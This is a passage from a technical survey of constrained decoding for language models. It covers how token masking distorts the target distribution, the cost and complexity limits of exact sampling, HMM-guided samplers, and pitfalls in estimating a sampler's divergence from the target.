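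Requirements on the end of a text usually violate the condition. Suppose a line must have exactly twenty tokens and the last must be "time". The mask barely restricts the first nineteen tokens, then forces "time" whether or not the word fits. The target distribution gives more probability than masking does to earlier words that lead naturally to "time".

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example adapted from Park and colleagues. A grammar accepts 00000 and all sixteen five-digit binary strings that start with 1. If the base model gives all 32 five-digit binary strings equal probability, the target distribution gives each of the 17 valid strings probability 1/17. Under masking, the first digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and 00000 is the only valid string that starts with 0. Masking therefore produces 00000 half the time, and the total variation distance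 from the target is 1/2 − 1/17 ≈ 0.44.

Park and colleagues tried this grammar on Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, with a prompt asking for a binary string that ends in 1. Without the grammar, the model complied around 90% of the time. With masking, all of its strings were grammatical, but only 30% ended in 1. The satisfaction rate did not reflect this loss because the constraint did not include the prompt's request.

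### How large the bias gets

Nie and colleagues measured the total variation distance between masking and the target in Qwen3-8B, using constraints with few enough valid strings to list. The distance ranged from 0.17 to 0.68 for JSON formats with between 3 and 24 valid strings, and was 0.996 for balanced brackets nested at most three deep and at most sixteen symbols long. The bracket result is an extreme case because Qwen3-8B had only about a one in ten million chance of producing a valid bracket string without the mask.

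With a toy model on the same bracket task, the distance was 0.42. Masked strings were longer than strings under the target, averaging 5.85 symbols against 2.77, and were nested more deeply. These experiments show that the bias can be large in a real model, but they don't measure it for long documents with free text, where nobody can list the valid outputs.

Drawing more outputs does not bring a masked sampler closer to the target distribution. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) used masking with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write test scripts for the database program SQLite. They report that the estimated divergence from the target did not fall as they generated more scripts.

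Checking the software against its own specification would not reveal the bias either. Many systems combine masking with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. Engineers call this speed-up lossless because it preserves the large model's distribution, but with a mask it preserves the masked distribution. Nie and colleagues confirmed this in 33 combinations of models and grammars, finding that outputs matched the masked distribution to within a total variation distance of 0.007.

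The error from masking is also bounded. Alpay and Senturk show that the KL divergence of a single masked step from the correct one is at most the log of the ratio between the highest and lowest future validity among the allowed tokens. In the A/B example the ratio is 90, so the bound is 4.50 nats, while the actual divergence is 1.84 nats. If the ratio is 1.1, the bound is about 0.1 nats, and total variation at that step is at most 0.22.

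A simpler bound for whole texts follows from the product formula. No surviving share exceeds 1, so masking gives every valid text at least its base-model probability, a(x) = Z · g(x). The total variation distance from the target is therefore at most 1 − Z, where Z is the base model's satisfaction rate. If a model follows the format 99% of the time, masking comes within 0.01 of the target. This is a good argument for masking with models that have learned the required format or are given it in the prompt. For the SQLite scripts, only 2 of 500 unmasked outputs were valid, so the bound is about 0.996 and guarantees very little. The masked sampler's own satisfaction rate is 100% in every case, so it does not show how close the sampler is to the target.

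### A sampler that sometimes fails can be closer

A sampler can also be accurate without satisfying the constraint every time. In the soft version of the target, g_β, we can choose β so that 99% of outputs satisfy the constraint. In the A/B example, sampling from g_β then returns the valid A text 9% of the time, the valid B text 90% and an invalid text 1%. Its total variation distance from g is 0.01, compared with 0.81 for masking, so it is much more accurate than masking even though it sometimes violates the constraint.

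KL(s‖g) reverses this ranking because it is infinite for the soft version and finite for masking. The table also includes the unmodified base model and a sampler that always returns the valid B text.

| Sampler in the A/B example | Satisfaction rate | Total variation from g | KL(s‖g) | KL(g‖s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token masking | 100% | 0.81 | 1.84 | 1.80 |
| Always B | 100% | 0.09 | 0.10 | infinite |
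| Soft version of the target | 99% | 0.01 | infinite | 0.01 |
| Base model | 9.9% | 0.90 | infinite | 2.31 |

KL(s‖g) is infinite for any sampler that ever violates the constraint, so it gives the same value for a sampler that fails once in a billion outputs as for the base model, which fails nine times in ten. It is useful for comparing samplers that never fail. KL(g‖s) can be finite for a sampler that sometimes fails, but it is infinite if the sampler never returns some output that has positive probability under g, as the row for always returning B shows.

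For samplers that sometimes fail, KL(g‖s) has the advantage of separating two kinds of error. Let μ be the satisfaction rate and s_b the distribution of the outputs that pass. On valid texts s(x) = μ · s_b(x), so

KL(g‖s) = −log μ + KL(g‖s_b)

The first term depends only on how often the sampler produces invalid text, and the second only on how it divides probability among valid texts. The terms are 0.01 and 0 for the soft version, and 0 and 1.80 for masking.

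Failures are often easy to repair, since a program can test each output, discard the ones that fail and draw again. Filtering the soft version this way gives outputs that follow g exactly, and takes about one extra draw per hundred outputs. Filtering does not correct the wrong proportions of masked outputs, because they all pass the test.

Total variation also has a weakness, because it treats a 1% chance of an invalid output the same as a 1% shift in probability between two valid ones. A million requests to the soft version would produce about 10,000 invalid texts, and a system that doesn't check its outputs would act on all of them. Anyone running such a system needs to know the satisfaction rate as well as a distance.

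### Fluency and diversity scores

Evaluations often add scores for fluency and diversity. A common fluency score is the average log-probability that a language model assigns to the outputs, and a common diversity score counts distinct words or phrases across them. These scores detect gross failures. The program that repeats one sentence has no diversity, and a sampler that forces "time" onto the end of unfinished lines will usually produce less fluent text.

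But each score is a single number, while a distribution over n valid texts has n − 1 free probabilities, so many distributions share the same scores. Suppose the constraint requires a one-sentence weather forecast. The target distribution produces sentences like "Rain in Leeds tomorrow" 91% of the time and "Sun in Leeds tomorrow" 9% of the time, with the same mix of towns in both groups. If a sampler swaps these percentages, its sentences are just as grammatical, mention the same towns equally often and always satisfy the constraint, but its total variation distance from the target is 0.82.

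A fluency score based on the base model's own probabilities would fall after this swap, because each sunny forecast is about a tenth as probable as the matching rainy one. But a higher score does not mean that a sampler is closer to the target. In the A/B example, the sampler that always returns B has an average log-probability under a of −2.41, higher than the target's −2.62, even though its output has no variety. Even a sampler whose average equals the target's can still have a different distribution.

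Constrained systems for rhyme, metre and music often produce strikingly good results. Pachet and Roy point out that we generally don't know which part of the valid set such a system explores, or whether it produces valid texts with the right probabilities.

### When any valid output will do

Some users need one valid output per request and don't care about the distribution it came from. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) used masking to extract facts from text, to identify which person or thing a name refers to, and to parse sentences. For each task, the evaluation scored a single output against a reference answer. Language models with masking substantially outperformed those without it and sometimes beat models trained for the task.

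Such results don't require s to be close to g. Masking also works with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable allowed token at each step instead of sampling. These users don't need a low total variation distance, but they do benefit from full constraint satisfaction because an invalid output is useless to them.

But few tasks treat all valid outputs as equally good. A parse tree can have balanced brackets and contain every word of the sentence but still be the wrong analysis. The choice among valid trees depends on the model, not the grammar, and masking can interfere with that choice even when the user wants only one output. In the A/B example, greedy decoding with a mask starts with A and returns the valid A text, although the valid B text is ten times as likely under the base model.

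The proportions matter more directly when users draw many outputs. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues generated their SQLite scripts for fuzzing, which tests a program by running it on many automatically generated inputs. The starting inputs must be valid, or the program rejects them, but they must also exercise different parts of its code. A hundred copies of one valid script would satisfy the constraint 100% of the time but test little more than a single copy.

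Sample frequencies can also serve as estimates. Someone might draw a thousand valid answers and use the share that agree to measure the model's confidence. With masking, about 90% of the answers in the A/B example would be the A text, but the base model's probability for that text, conditioned on a valid answer, is 9%.

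## Theoretical limits on exact and efficient sampling

A simple way to sample exactly from the target distribution g is to draw texts from the base model until one satisfies the constraint, but this takes more draws as valid texts become rarer. Faster methods either approximate g or require a simple model and a simple constraint, and complexity theory partly explains why.

### Rejection sampling from the base model

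Rejection sampling draws a complete text x from the base model a, returns it if b(x) = 1, and otherwise discards it and draws again. A particular valid text x comes out on the kth draw with probability (1 − Z)^(k−1) · a(x), because the first k − 1 draws must fail. Adding up over all k gives

s(x) = a(x) · [1 + (1 − Z) + (1 − Z)² + …] = a(x) / Z = g(x)

Each draw passes with probability Z, so the average number of draws is 1/Z. Since KL(g‖a) = −log Z, this average equals exp(KL(g‖a)), and each extra nat of divergence between the base model and the target multiplies it by about 2.7. For Gemma-2B and the string "amazing", Z = 0.0023 and KL(g‖a) = 6.07, so one 30-token text takes an average of 435 draws, or about 13,000 tokens. One request in ten takes more than 1,000 draws. Qwen3-8B satisfied the bracket constraint once in ten million attempts, so one text that satisfies it would take about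 ten million draws.

For some constraints, a program can abandon a draw early. Stopping a JSON text at the first error that no continuation can repair saves tokens without changing the output distribution. It doesn't reduce the number of draws, and it saves no tokens when the text must contain "amazing", because the word can still appear at the last token.

Pachet and Roy list rejection sampling among the procedures that bias constrained generation. It does introduce bias if the program stops after a fixed number of draws and returns an invalid or repaired text, but not if the program keeps drawing texts from the base model until one satisfies the constraint.

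With prompts, the expected number of draws is 1/Z(x) for each prompt x, and the prompts with the lowest pass rates dominate the average. In the A/B example, if the first token is again the prompt and 90% of users type A, a request takes an average of 100 draws for A and 1.1 for B, or about 90 across all requests. Dividing 1 by the overall pass rate of 9.9% would give an incorrect average of about 10.

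### Fine-tuning and the softmax

Fine-tuning can make invalid texts rarer but not impossible. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a constraint that forbids the token "bad". A developer could sample many texts from the base model, delete those that contain "bad", and fine-tune on the rest. The fine-tuned model would still compute a finite score for "bad" at each step, and softmax turns every finite score into a positive probability. The same argument applies to reinforcement learning and other training methods that only change the model's parameters, so the trained model can still produce any text that the base model could.

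The remaining probability may be tiny, but it adds up over a long text. If training reduces "bad" to one in a million at each step, about one 1,000-token text in a thousand will contain it. To make "bad" 10¹² times less probable than another token, training must push its score 27.6 below the other token's, and a probability of zero would need an infinite gap. Rounding in real hardware can produce exact zeros, but not reliably at the tokens that the constraint forbids. Fine-tuning may well make failures rare enough for a user to accept, but it does not guarantee that "bad" never appears. Masking "bad" does guarantee this, but it causes the distortion described in the previous section.

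### Targets that no fast autoregressive model matches

An autoregressive model that may assign exact zeros can always represent g in principle, since the exact next-token rule multiplies a(v | y) by future validity. However, computing those probabilities in a reasonable time is difficult. A computation is polynomial-time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Standard neural language models run in polynomial time.

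Kim and colleagues prove that, if P ≠ NP, some polynomial-time autoregressive model a and polynomial-time constraint b have a target g that no polynomial-time autoregressive model matches. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose proposed solutions a program can check in polynomial time. Most researchers believe the two classes differ.

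The proof uses the satisfiability problem, which is as hard as any problem in NP. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true (1) and false (0) to a formula's variables makes the formula true. For example, the assignment 10 (x₁ true, x₂ false) satisfies "(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or not x₂)". Checking one assignment is quick, but a formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ possible assignments.

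1. Let the base model a give positive probability to every formula followed by every candidate assignment, whether or not the assignment satisfies the formula. A model that writes random symbols will do.
2. Let b accept a text if it consists of a well-formed formula followed by an assignment that satisfies it. A program can check this in polynomial time.
3. The target g then gives positive probability to satisfied formulas only. It begins a text with a particular formula if and only if some assignment satisfies that formula.
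4. Suppose a polynomial-time autoregressive model matched g. We could feed it any formula and multiply its next-token probabilities along the way. A positive product would mean that the formula is satisfiable, and zero would mean that it is not. This would solve satisfiability in polynomial time, which contradicts P ≠ NP.

The argument depends only on which texts have positive probability, so it also rules out any such model that produces exactly the valid texts but in the wrong proportions. However, Kim and colleagues define an autoregressive model as one that passes finite scores through softmax, which gives every token a positive probability. Under that definition, no model can match a target that forbids any text, whether or not P = NP. The assumption that P ≠ NP matters only if we also allow models that mask tokens, which is the more interesting case.

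The construction comes from Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*. They directly defined a distribution over texts that consist of a formula followed by a satisfying assignment, giving each such text of n symbols a score of (1/3)^(n+1). Kim and colleagues showed that conditioning an ordinary model on an easily checked constraint produces a similar distribution.

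Lin and colleagues make a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP and get a broader result, which covers models whose number of parameters grows polynomially with the length of the text, however much data and computation went into training them. They also prove that, for some targets, any such model that assigns every valid text positive probability must assign some invalid text at least as much probability as some valid one, so no probability threshold can separate valid from invalid text.

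### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about the worst case. Some constraints, such as a required opening, are easy, and nobody has proved that ordinary requirements like containing "amazing" are hard for the language models in use. Kim and colleagues say they know of no way to match g exactly for such keyword constraints and doubt that one exists, but offer no proof.

It also concerns exact equality, so a fast model might still come close to g. Lin and colleagues do show that, for some distributions, no polynomial-time method, even a randomized one, can estimate every positive next-symbol probability to within a constant factor. But this result rules out only methods that are accurate after every prefix, including prefixes that almost never occur. KL(g‖s) and total variation distance give little weight to errors after rare prefixes. In Lin and colleagues' satisfiability example,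 each extra symbol divides a text's score by three but at most doubles the number of texts, so long formulas are exponentially rare. A model could be wrong about all formulas above some length and still have a small total variation distance from the target.

The theorem also does not show that g is hard to sample by other means. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) considers texts that state a large number and then its two prime factors. A program can draw the primes first, multiply them and print the text in order. An autoregressive model has to generate the product before the primes, so to continue correctly it must factor the product, which researchers believe is hard.

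Similarly, a program can choose an assignment first and then write a formula that the assignment satisfies. Lin and colleagues show that autoregressive models with hidden text avoid the limit in this way, and they mention models that write intermediate reasoning before an answer as a practical example. However, computing the probability of a visible text then requires summing over all the hidden texts that could have led to it.

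Changing the order does not help if the user's prompt is the formula. Sampling from g(y | x) then means finding a satisfying assignment, so any sampler that always ran in polynomial time would solve satisfiability.

### Filtering an approximate proposal

We can train a proposal q to be close to g, without matching it exactly, and apply rejection sampling to its draws. Kim and colleagues call this combination GUARD. Let A be the acceptance rate, the share of draws from q that satisfy b. The accepted texts have the distribution s(x) = q(x)b(x)/A, by the same calculation as for the base model.

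For a valid text, q(x) = A · s(x). The identity that the previous section used to separate a sampler's failures from its wrong proportions therefore gives Kim and colleagues' second theorem:

KL(g‖q) = KL(g‖s) − log A

Filtering discards samples that violate the constraint, so failures add sampling time but don't reach the user. The proposal's divergence from the target, KL(g‖q), is the sum of the filtered sampler's divergence, KL(g‖s), and −log A, where A is the probability that a draw is accepted. Neither term can be negative, so if KL(g‖q) is 1 nat, the filtered sampler is at most 1 nat from the target and needs at most e ≈ 2.7 draws on average.

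The table applies the theorem to four proposals in the A/B example, the last two of which are invented. The columns for valid texts show each text's probability under q before filtering.

| Proposal q | Valid A | Valid B | Acceptance rate | Average draws | KL(g‖s) | KL(g‖q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.009 | 0.09 | 9.9% | 10.1 | 0 | 2.31 |
| Token masking | 0.9 | 0.1 | 100% | 1 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
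| Close approximation | 0.10 | 0.72 | 82% | 1.2 | 0.005 | 0.20 |
| Strong bias toward A | 0.95 | 0.0001 | 95% | 1.05 | 8.02 | 8.07 |

Filtering samples from the base model sacrifices only efficiency, whereas masking sacrifices only accuracy. The proposal biased toward A has a higher acceptance rate than the close approximation, but its filtered outputs are 8 nats from the target because it almost never produces the text that has 91% probability under the target.

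Kim and colleagues observed such a case in Gemma-2B. Their sampler writes 29 tokens freely and then, if "amazing" has not appeared, forces it as the thirtieth. Every output satisfies the constraint, but KL(g‖s) is 6.06 nats, almost the same as the base model's 6.07. Texts that contain the word earlier keep their base-model probability, which is 435 times smaller than their probability under g, while nearly all the sampler's outputs have the word forced as the last token.

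A more careful acceptance rule can remove the inaccuracy. If M is at least a(x)/q(x) for every valid text x, accepting each valid draw with probability a(x)/(M · q(x)) makes the output distribution exactly g and takes M/Z draws on average. For masking, a(x)/q(x) is the product of the surviving shares, so M = 1 always works, but it requires an average of 1/Z draws, as with the base model. In the A/B example, the smallest possible M is 0.9, which reduces the average from 10.1 draws to 9.1. With a trained neural proposal, M is usually unknown.

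### The difficulty of computing future validity

Given the future validity h of every prefix, a sampler could apply the exact next-token rule and discard no draws. But h is hard to compute because it is a sum over all possible continuations. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with texts that must end in "love".

An efficient general method is unlikely to exist, even for very simple constraints. Pachet and Roy prove that computing Z is #P-hard even for a constraint on length alone, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem of counting solutions that a program can check quickly. Their proof uses a base model that writes m random bits and reads them as an assignment to a fixed formula. If the assignment satisfies the formula, the model ends the text there. Otherwise, it writes one more symbol before the end marker. The probability that the text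 ends right after the m bits is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2^m, so computing Z for that length gives the number of solutions. The problem is also #P-hard for a required number of syllables, since every token could have one syllable.

Pachet and Roy's example combines a trivial constraint with a complicated base model. Nie and colleagues prove #P-hardness for the opposite combination, in which the model draws each token independently from the same distribution and the constraint is a context-free grammar, which can describe nested structures like brackets within brackets. Not all such grammars are hard, and Nie and colleagues compute h exactly for brackets with limited nesting and length. *On the Complexity of Language Membership for Probabilistic Words* (2025) investigates for which formal languages a program can compute, in polynomial time, the probability that a random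 word belongs to the language.

| Base model | Constraint: deterministic finite automaton | Constraint: any context-free grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of internal states | Polynomial time | #P-hard |
| Any polynomial-time autoregressive model | #P-hard | #P-hard |

These results concern exact computation, but h can also be estimated from random continuations. Estimating a probability of 0.0023 to within about 10% takes some 43,000 continuations, and the next-token rule needs an estimate for every candidate token. Rejection sampling, by contrast, would produce an exact sample after about 435 draws on average.

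Small values of h also require very precise estimates. Nie and colleagues show that if every estimate is within δ of the true value, the next-token distribution is within δ/(h̄ − δ) of the correct one in total variation. Here h̄ is the average future validity under masking, and δ must be smaller than h̄. At the first token of the "amazing" task, h̄ is 0.0023, so the bound guarantees a distance of at most 0.1 only if the estimates are accurate to about 0.0002.

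### Hidden Markov models and finite automata

One compromise, based on the tractable cell of the table, is to compute completion probabilities in a simpler model that approximates the language model. GeLaTo, the method in *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (2023), does this with a hidden Markov model (HMM). An HMM moves at random among a fixed number of hidden states and emits one token at each step. The probabilities of the emitted token and the next state depend only on the current state.

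A finite automaton represents the constraint. It reads a text one token at a time and stores only its current state, one of finitely many. If we treat "amazing" as a single token, two states are enough, one for texts that don't yet contain it and one for texts that do. In the HMM, the hidden state and the automaton state together summarise everything about the past that matters for future validity.

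A program computes the completion probabilities backwards from the end of the sequence. With no tokens left, the probability is 1 if the automaton is in an accepting state and 0 otherwise. With more tokens left, it is the average of the probabilities one step later, weighted by the probability of each next hidden state and token. For 1,000 hidden states, two automaton states and 30 tokens, the program stores about 60,000 values, while a vocabulary of 50,000 allows around 10¹⁴¹ sequences of that length.

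Suppose one hidden state is typical of reviews and emits "amazing" 2% of the time, another is typical of manuals and emits it 0.01% of the time, and the HMM never changes state. With ten tokens left, the probability that the word appears is 18% from the review state and 0.1% from the manual state. The HMM can therefore give more weight to tokens that suggest a review well before the word appears.

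The sampler combines these probabilities, written ĥ, with the language model's next-token probabilities. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) gives the rule as

s(v | y) = a(v | y) · ĥ(yv) / Σᵤ a(u | y) · ĥ(yu)

where u runs over the vocabulary. The calculation of ĥ is exact for the HMM and a deterministic automaton. Constraint satisfaction is exact too, because ĥ is zero for any token that leaves no valid ending within the length limit. But s equals g only if ĥ has the same ratios between tokens as the language model's own future validity, and an HMM only approximates those ratios.

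In the A/B example, suppose the HMM estimates the probability of a valid completion as 0.02 after A, instead of the true 0.01, and correctly as 0.9 after B. The sampler then returns the valid A text 17% of the time instead of 9%. Its total variation distance from the target is 0.08, compared with 0.81 for masking, and all its outputs are valid. An error that scaled both estimates by the same factor would have cancelled. In longer texts, errors at successive steps can add up.

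Ctrl-G, from *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (2024), extends the approach to any constraint that a deterministic finite automaton can express. It pairs a 7-billion-parameter language model with a 2-billion-parameter HMM. The same trained HMM can be used for many constraints, whereas a GUARD proposal is trained for one. However, Kim and colleagues note that the work on GeLaTo and Ctrl-G evaluated outputs by their performance on tasks, not by their distance from g. GeLaTo satisfied its constraints 100% of the time and scored high on similarity to reference texts, but neither result measures that distance.

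Nondeterministic automata can have several possible moves for the same token. They can be exponentially smaller than deterministic ones, but they may accept the same text along several paths. For example, an automaton that can count any one occurrence of "amazing" has two accepting paths for a text that contains the word twice. Dang and colleagues note that turning an automaton directly into an HMM weights each text by its number of accepting paths. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* instead estimates the completion probabilities with repeated random runs and tests the finished text exactly. The result is therefore approximate even with respect to the HMM.

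Many requirements, such as a classifier's judgement that a story ends happily, have no practical automaton. GUARD can handle them because it only has to test finished texts. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) keeps the HMM and uses it to estimate how likely a continuation is to have a quality such as safety or a certain style. This steers the language model toward the quality but does not guarantee it.

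## Measuring a sampler's error

The A/B example has two valid texts, so we can work out a sampler's distance from the target by hand. For a real model, we usually can't list the valid texts, so researchers estimate the distance from a batch of outputs. Some of these estimates look best when the sampler misses most of the target.

### Importance weights

Suppose we can compute the probability s(x) with which a sampler returns a text x. We draw x₁, …, x_N from s and give each draw the importance weight

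wᵢ = a(xᵢ) b(xᵢ) / s(xᵢ)

The average weight estimates the normalising constant:

Ẑ = (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ

This works because s cancels. The expected weight is Σₓ s(x) · a(x)b(x)/s(x), which is Σₓ a(x)b(x) = Z. Since g(x)/s(x) equals w(x)/Z, the same weights also give the distances:

KL(g‖s) ≈ Σᵢ wᵢ log wᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ − log Ẑ

KL(s‖g) ≈ log Ẑ − (1/N) Σᵢ log wᵢ

TV(g, s) ≈ (1/2N) Σᵢ |wᵢ/Ẑ − 1|

KL(g‖s) is an average over texts from g, but the draws come from s, so the formula weights each draw by wᵢ.

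Token masking in the A/B example returns the valid A text 90% of the time and the valid B text 10% of the time. The weights are 0.009/0.9 = 0.01 for A and 0.09/0.1 = 0.9 for B. Ten draws with nine A texts and one B text give the correct values, Ẑ = 0.099, KL(g‖s) = 1.80 and a total variation distance of 0.81. But about 35% of ten-draw batches contain no B text. In those batches every weight is 0.01, so the estimated divergence and total variation distance are both zero.

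The formulas require s(x), the probability of each draw. For masking and for samplers guided by a hidden Markov model, s(x) is a product of next-token probabilities that the software already computes. For a filtered proposal, s(x) is q(x)b(x)/A, so we also need an estimate of the acceptance rate A. For a Markov chain, or a program that draws ten texts and returns one, many different runs can produce the same text, so s(x) is the sum of the probabilities of all those runs.

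The formulas also require s(x) to be positive wherever the target g(x) is. The common practice of sampling only from the k most probable tokens at each step violates this, because it gives probability zero to every text that contains a token outside the top k at its step.

Even with full coverage, estimates from small batches can be inaccurate. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) points out that the plain estimate of KL divergence, an average of log ratios over draws, can be negative, although the true divergence never is. If we know Z and draw a single B text from the masked sampler, the estimate of KL(s‖g) is log(0.1/0.909) ≈ −2.21, while the true value is 1.84. Using Ẑ in place of Z rules out negative values, but the estimate from that single draw is then zero, which is still too low.

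### Texts that the sampler never returns

If a sampler always returns the valid A text, every draw has s(x) = 1 and weight 0.009. The effective sample size, (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ², is a standard check on importance weights. It roughly measures how many independent draws from the target would be as informative as the batch. Because the weights here are constant, it equals N, the best possible value. The estimated divergences and total variation distance are all zero.

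But this sampler never returns the text that has 91% of the target's probability. Its total variation distance from g is 0.91, and KL(g‖s) is infinite. The only error we could notice is in Ẑ, which is 0.009 instead of 0.099. When s does not cover the target, Ẑ converges to Z multiplied by the target's total probability on the texts that s can return. Here that probability is 0.009/0.099 = 9.1%.

Sampling from the base model reveals the error, because the share of its texts that satisfy the constraint estimates Z without depending on s. A thousand draws would give about 99 valid texts, with a standard error of about 9, which is far too many to be consistent with Ẑ = 0.009. Dividing Ẑ by this share then estimates how much of the target distribution the sampler covers.

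A sampler that covers the target in principle can fail in nearly the same way. The previous section's proposal with a strong bias toward A produces the valid A text with probability 0.95 and the valid B text with probability 0.0001. A batch of 1,000 draws has a 90% chance of containing no B text. We would then estimate Z as about 0.009, with an effective sample size of around 950, and KL(g‖q) as about 0.05 nats, although the true divergence is 8.07 nats. If a batch contains one valid B text, that text has a weight of 900 and Ẑ jumps to about 0.91. The estimate of Z is correct on average, but almost every batch gives a value far from 0.099.

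If we normalize the weights to sum to 1, the estimate of KL(g‖s) from N draws equals log N minus the entropy of the normalized weights. Entropy is never negative, so the estimate can't exceed log N. With 1,000 draws the limit is 6.91 nats, which is too low to show a divergence of 8.07. An estimate near log N usually means that the batch was too small.

If we can afford exact samples from g, we can avoid these problems by averaging over them instead:

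KL(g‖s) ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ log [a(xᵢ)/s(xᵢ)] − log Z, with xᵢ drawn from g

The sampler that always returns A has s(x) = 0 for every B text. About ten in eleven exact samples would be B texts, so the estimate would become infinite within the first few samples. Rejection sampling can supply a thousand exact samples with about 435,000 draws from Gemma-2B for the "amazing" constraint, which is practical, but would need about ten billion draws from Qwen3-8B for the bracket constraint.

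### The divergence measure in work on grammars

Several papers on grammar constraints report a simpler measure, which needs neither s(x) nor Z. Let ŝ(x) be the share of the N observed samples that are equal to x. The measure is the divergence from this empirical distribution to the base model:

KL(ŝ‖a) = Σₓ ŝ(x) log [ŝ(x)/a(x)]

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues took this measure from Park and colleagues. They justify it by showing that, for valid samples, the divergence from the base model, KL(ŝ‖a), and the divergence from the target, KL(ŝ‖g), differ only by a constant. The constant is −log Z, as in the Pythagorean identity, so a lower KL(ŝ‖a) means a lower KL(ŝ‖g). *AdapTrack* (2025), which proposes another way to correct masking, uses the same measure and justification.

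However, ŝ is a handful of observed texts and not the sampler's distribution s. When all N samples are different, each has a share of 1/N and the measure becomes

KL(ŝ‖a) = −log N − (1/N) Σᵢ log a(xᵢ)

For a fixed N, this is the negative average log-probability of the samples under the base model. A sampler therefore scores better by returning likely texts, even if it returns them far too often.

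An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose the base model gives probability 0.04 to each of ten texts and 0.0001 to each of 6,000 others, and all of them are valid, so that g = a. One sampler returns only the ten likely texts, each equally often. Ten draws that happen to cover all ten score −log 10 − log 0.04 ≈ 0.92. Ten draws from an exact sampler contain, on average, four likely texts and six rare ones, and such a set scores 4.51 if all ten texts are different. Lower scores are better, so the first sampler does much better on this measure, although it never returns the 6,000 rare texts, which hold 60% of the target's probability.

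More draws fix this slowly. With 1,000 draws, the exact sampler scores about 1.4, because most of its 600 or so rare texts appear once, which gives each a share of 0.001 instead of 0.0001. It starts to score better than the other sampler somewhere between 2,000 and 3,000 draws, and at 10,000 it scores about 0.34. For programs or database scripts, where even the most likely output may have a tiny probability, no practical number of draws would be enough.

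The measure penalises repetition by at most log N, where N is the number of samples. A sampler that returns the same script 100 times scores 20 if the base model gives that script a log-probability of −20. If 100 different exact samples have an average log-probability of −40, they score 40 − log 100 ≈ 35.4. The measure therefore ranks the sampler with a single output as closer to the target.

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues ran each variant of their sampler 100 times per task. When the outputs are long and mostly different, their comparisons mainly show which method returns texts with higher probability under the base model. That can be informative, since masking often makes the model produce unlikely texts, but it doesn't establish that the method with the lowest score is nearest to g. For short outputs with few valid strings, such as the 17 binary strings in the earlier example, a few hundred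 draws are enough for ŝ to resemble s, and the measure is sound.

*AdapTrack* also computes the measure over a sliding window of a quarter of the samples. Because N stays fixed, this shows whether an adaptive method is changing as it runs, but the measure still favours likely texts within each window. Scoring N exact samples from g in the same way would be a better safeguard. In the invented case, the exact samples score 4.51, so a sampler that scores 0.92 is returning too many likely texts.

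Özgü and colleagues instead estimate the target from k distinct valid outputs of the base model. These texts don't depend on the sampler under test, so a sampler cannot improve its score by avoiding rare regions of the target. But the result depends on k. In the four grammars they plot, the measured divergence of ASAp, the adaptive sampler of Park and colleagues, rises as k grows, while that of Özgü and colleagues' method stays low. Testing only a small k would therefore have made ASAp look closer to the target than it does at a larger k.

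### What a Markov chain's guarantee leaves open

In the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard Markov chain Monte Carlo method, a proposal q(x′ | x) suggests a new text x′ given the current text x, and the chain moves there with probability

min{1, [g(x′) q(x | x′)] / [g(x) q(x′ | x)]}

Otherwise the chain stays at x. Under g, this rule makes being at x and moving to x′ as probable as being at x′ and moving to x, a condition called detailed balance. A chain that starts with distribution g therefore keeps that distribution. If the chain can also get from any valid text to any other and doesn't cycle with a fixed period, it converges to g from every starting point.

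The theorem shows that the chain's mixing time is finite, but not how long it is. *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (Du, Amini and colleagues, 2024) defines the mixing time as the smallest number of steps after which the chain is within a chosen total variation distance of its limit, whatever its starting text.

Suppose the chain in the A/B example starts with a masked text and proposes a fresh one at each step, as in one variant of Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues' sampler. At A, it proposes B a tenth of the time and always accepts. At B, it nearly always proposes A but accepts only about one in 90 of those proposals, so it moves to A with probability 0.01 per step. Its total variation distance from g is 0.81 at the start, 0.25 after ten steps and 0.01 after 38. After ten steps, it still returns A 34% of the time instead of 9%.

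Now suppose the proposal returns the valid B text once in 10,000 attempts and A otherwise. The same theorem applies, but a chain that starts at A needs about 41,000 steps to come within 0.01 of the target. After 1,000 steps, nine chains out of ten have never left A. A common check is to see whether several chains agree, and here most would agree on A. Starting a chain at B would reveal the problem, since it would almost certainly stay there, but we would first need to know that the B text exists. Importance weights don't help either, because we usually can't compute the probability that a long chain ends at a given text.

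Real text can trap a chain in the same way. *A Block Metropolis-Hastings Sampler for Controllable Energy-based Text Generation* (Forristal, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2023) describes a chain that changes one token at a time and is meant to turn "How are you?" into "How art thou?". It must pass through the ungrammatical "How art you?", a step the acceptance rule will probably reject. The paper's sampler instead prompts Google's language model Flan-T5-XXL to rewrite the whole sentence at each step.

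Flan-T5-XXL often returned the sentence unchanged, which slowed the chain down. To counter this, the researchers altered the acceptance rule. The correct rule uses the probability of rewriting x′ back into x, whereas theirs uses the probability of leaving x unchanged. They acknowledge that the usual guarantee would require a proof, which they don't give.

The change can alter the distribution to which the chain converges. Suppose two texts X and Y have equal target probability. The rewriting model turns X into Y 10% of the time and Y into X 50% of the time, and otherwise leaves the text unchanged. Under the correct rule, the chain spends half its time at each text. Under the altered rule, it accepts every move and spends five-sixths of its time at X.

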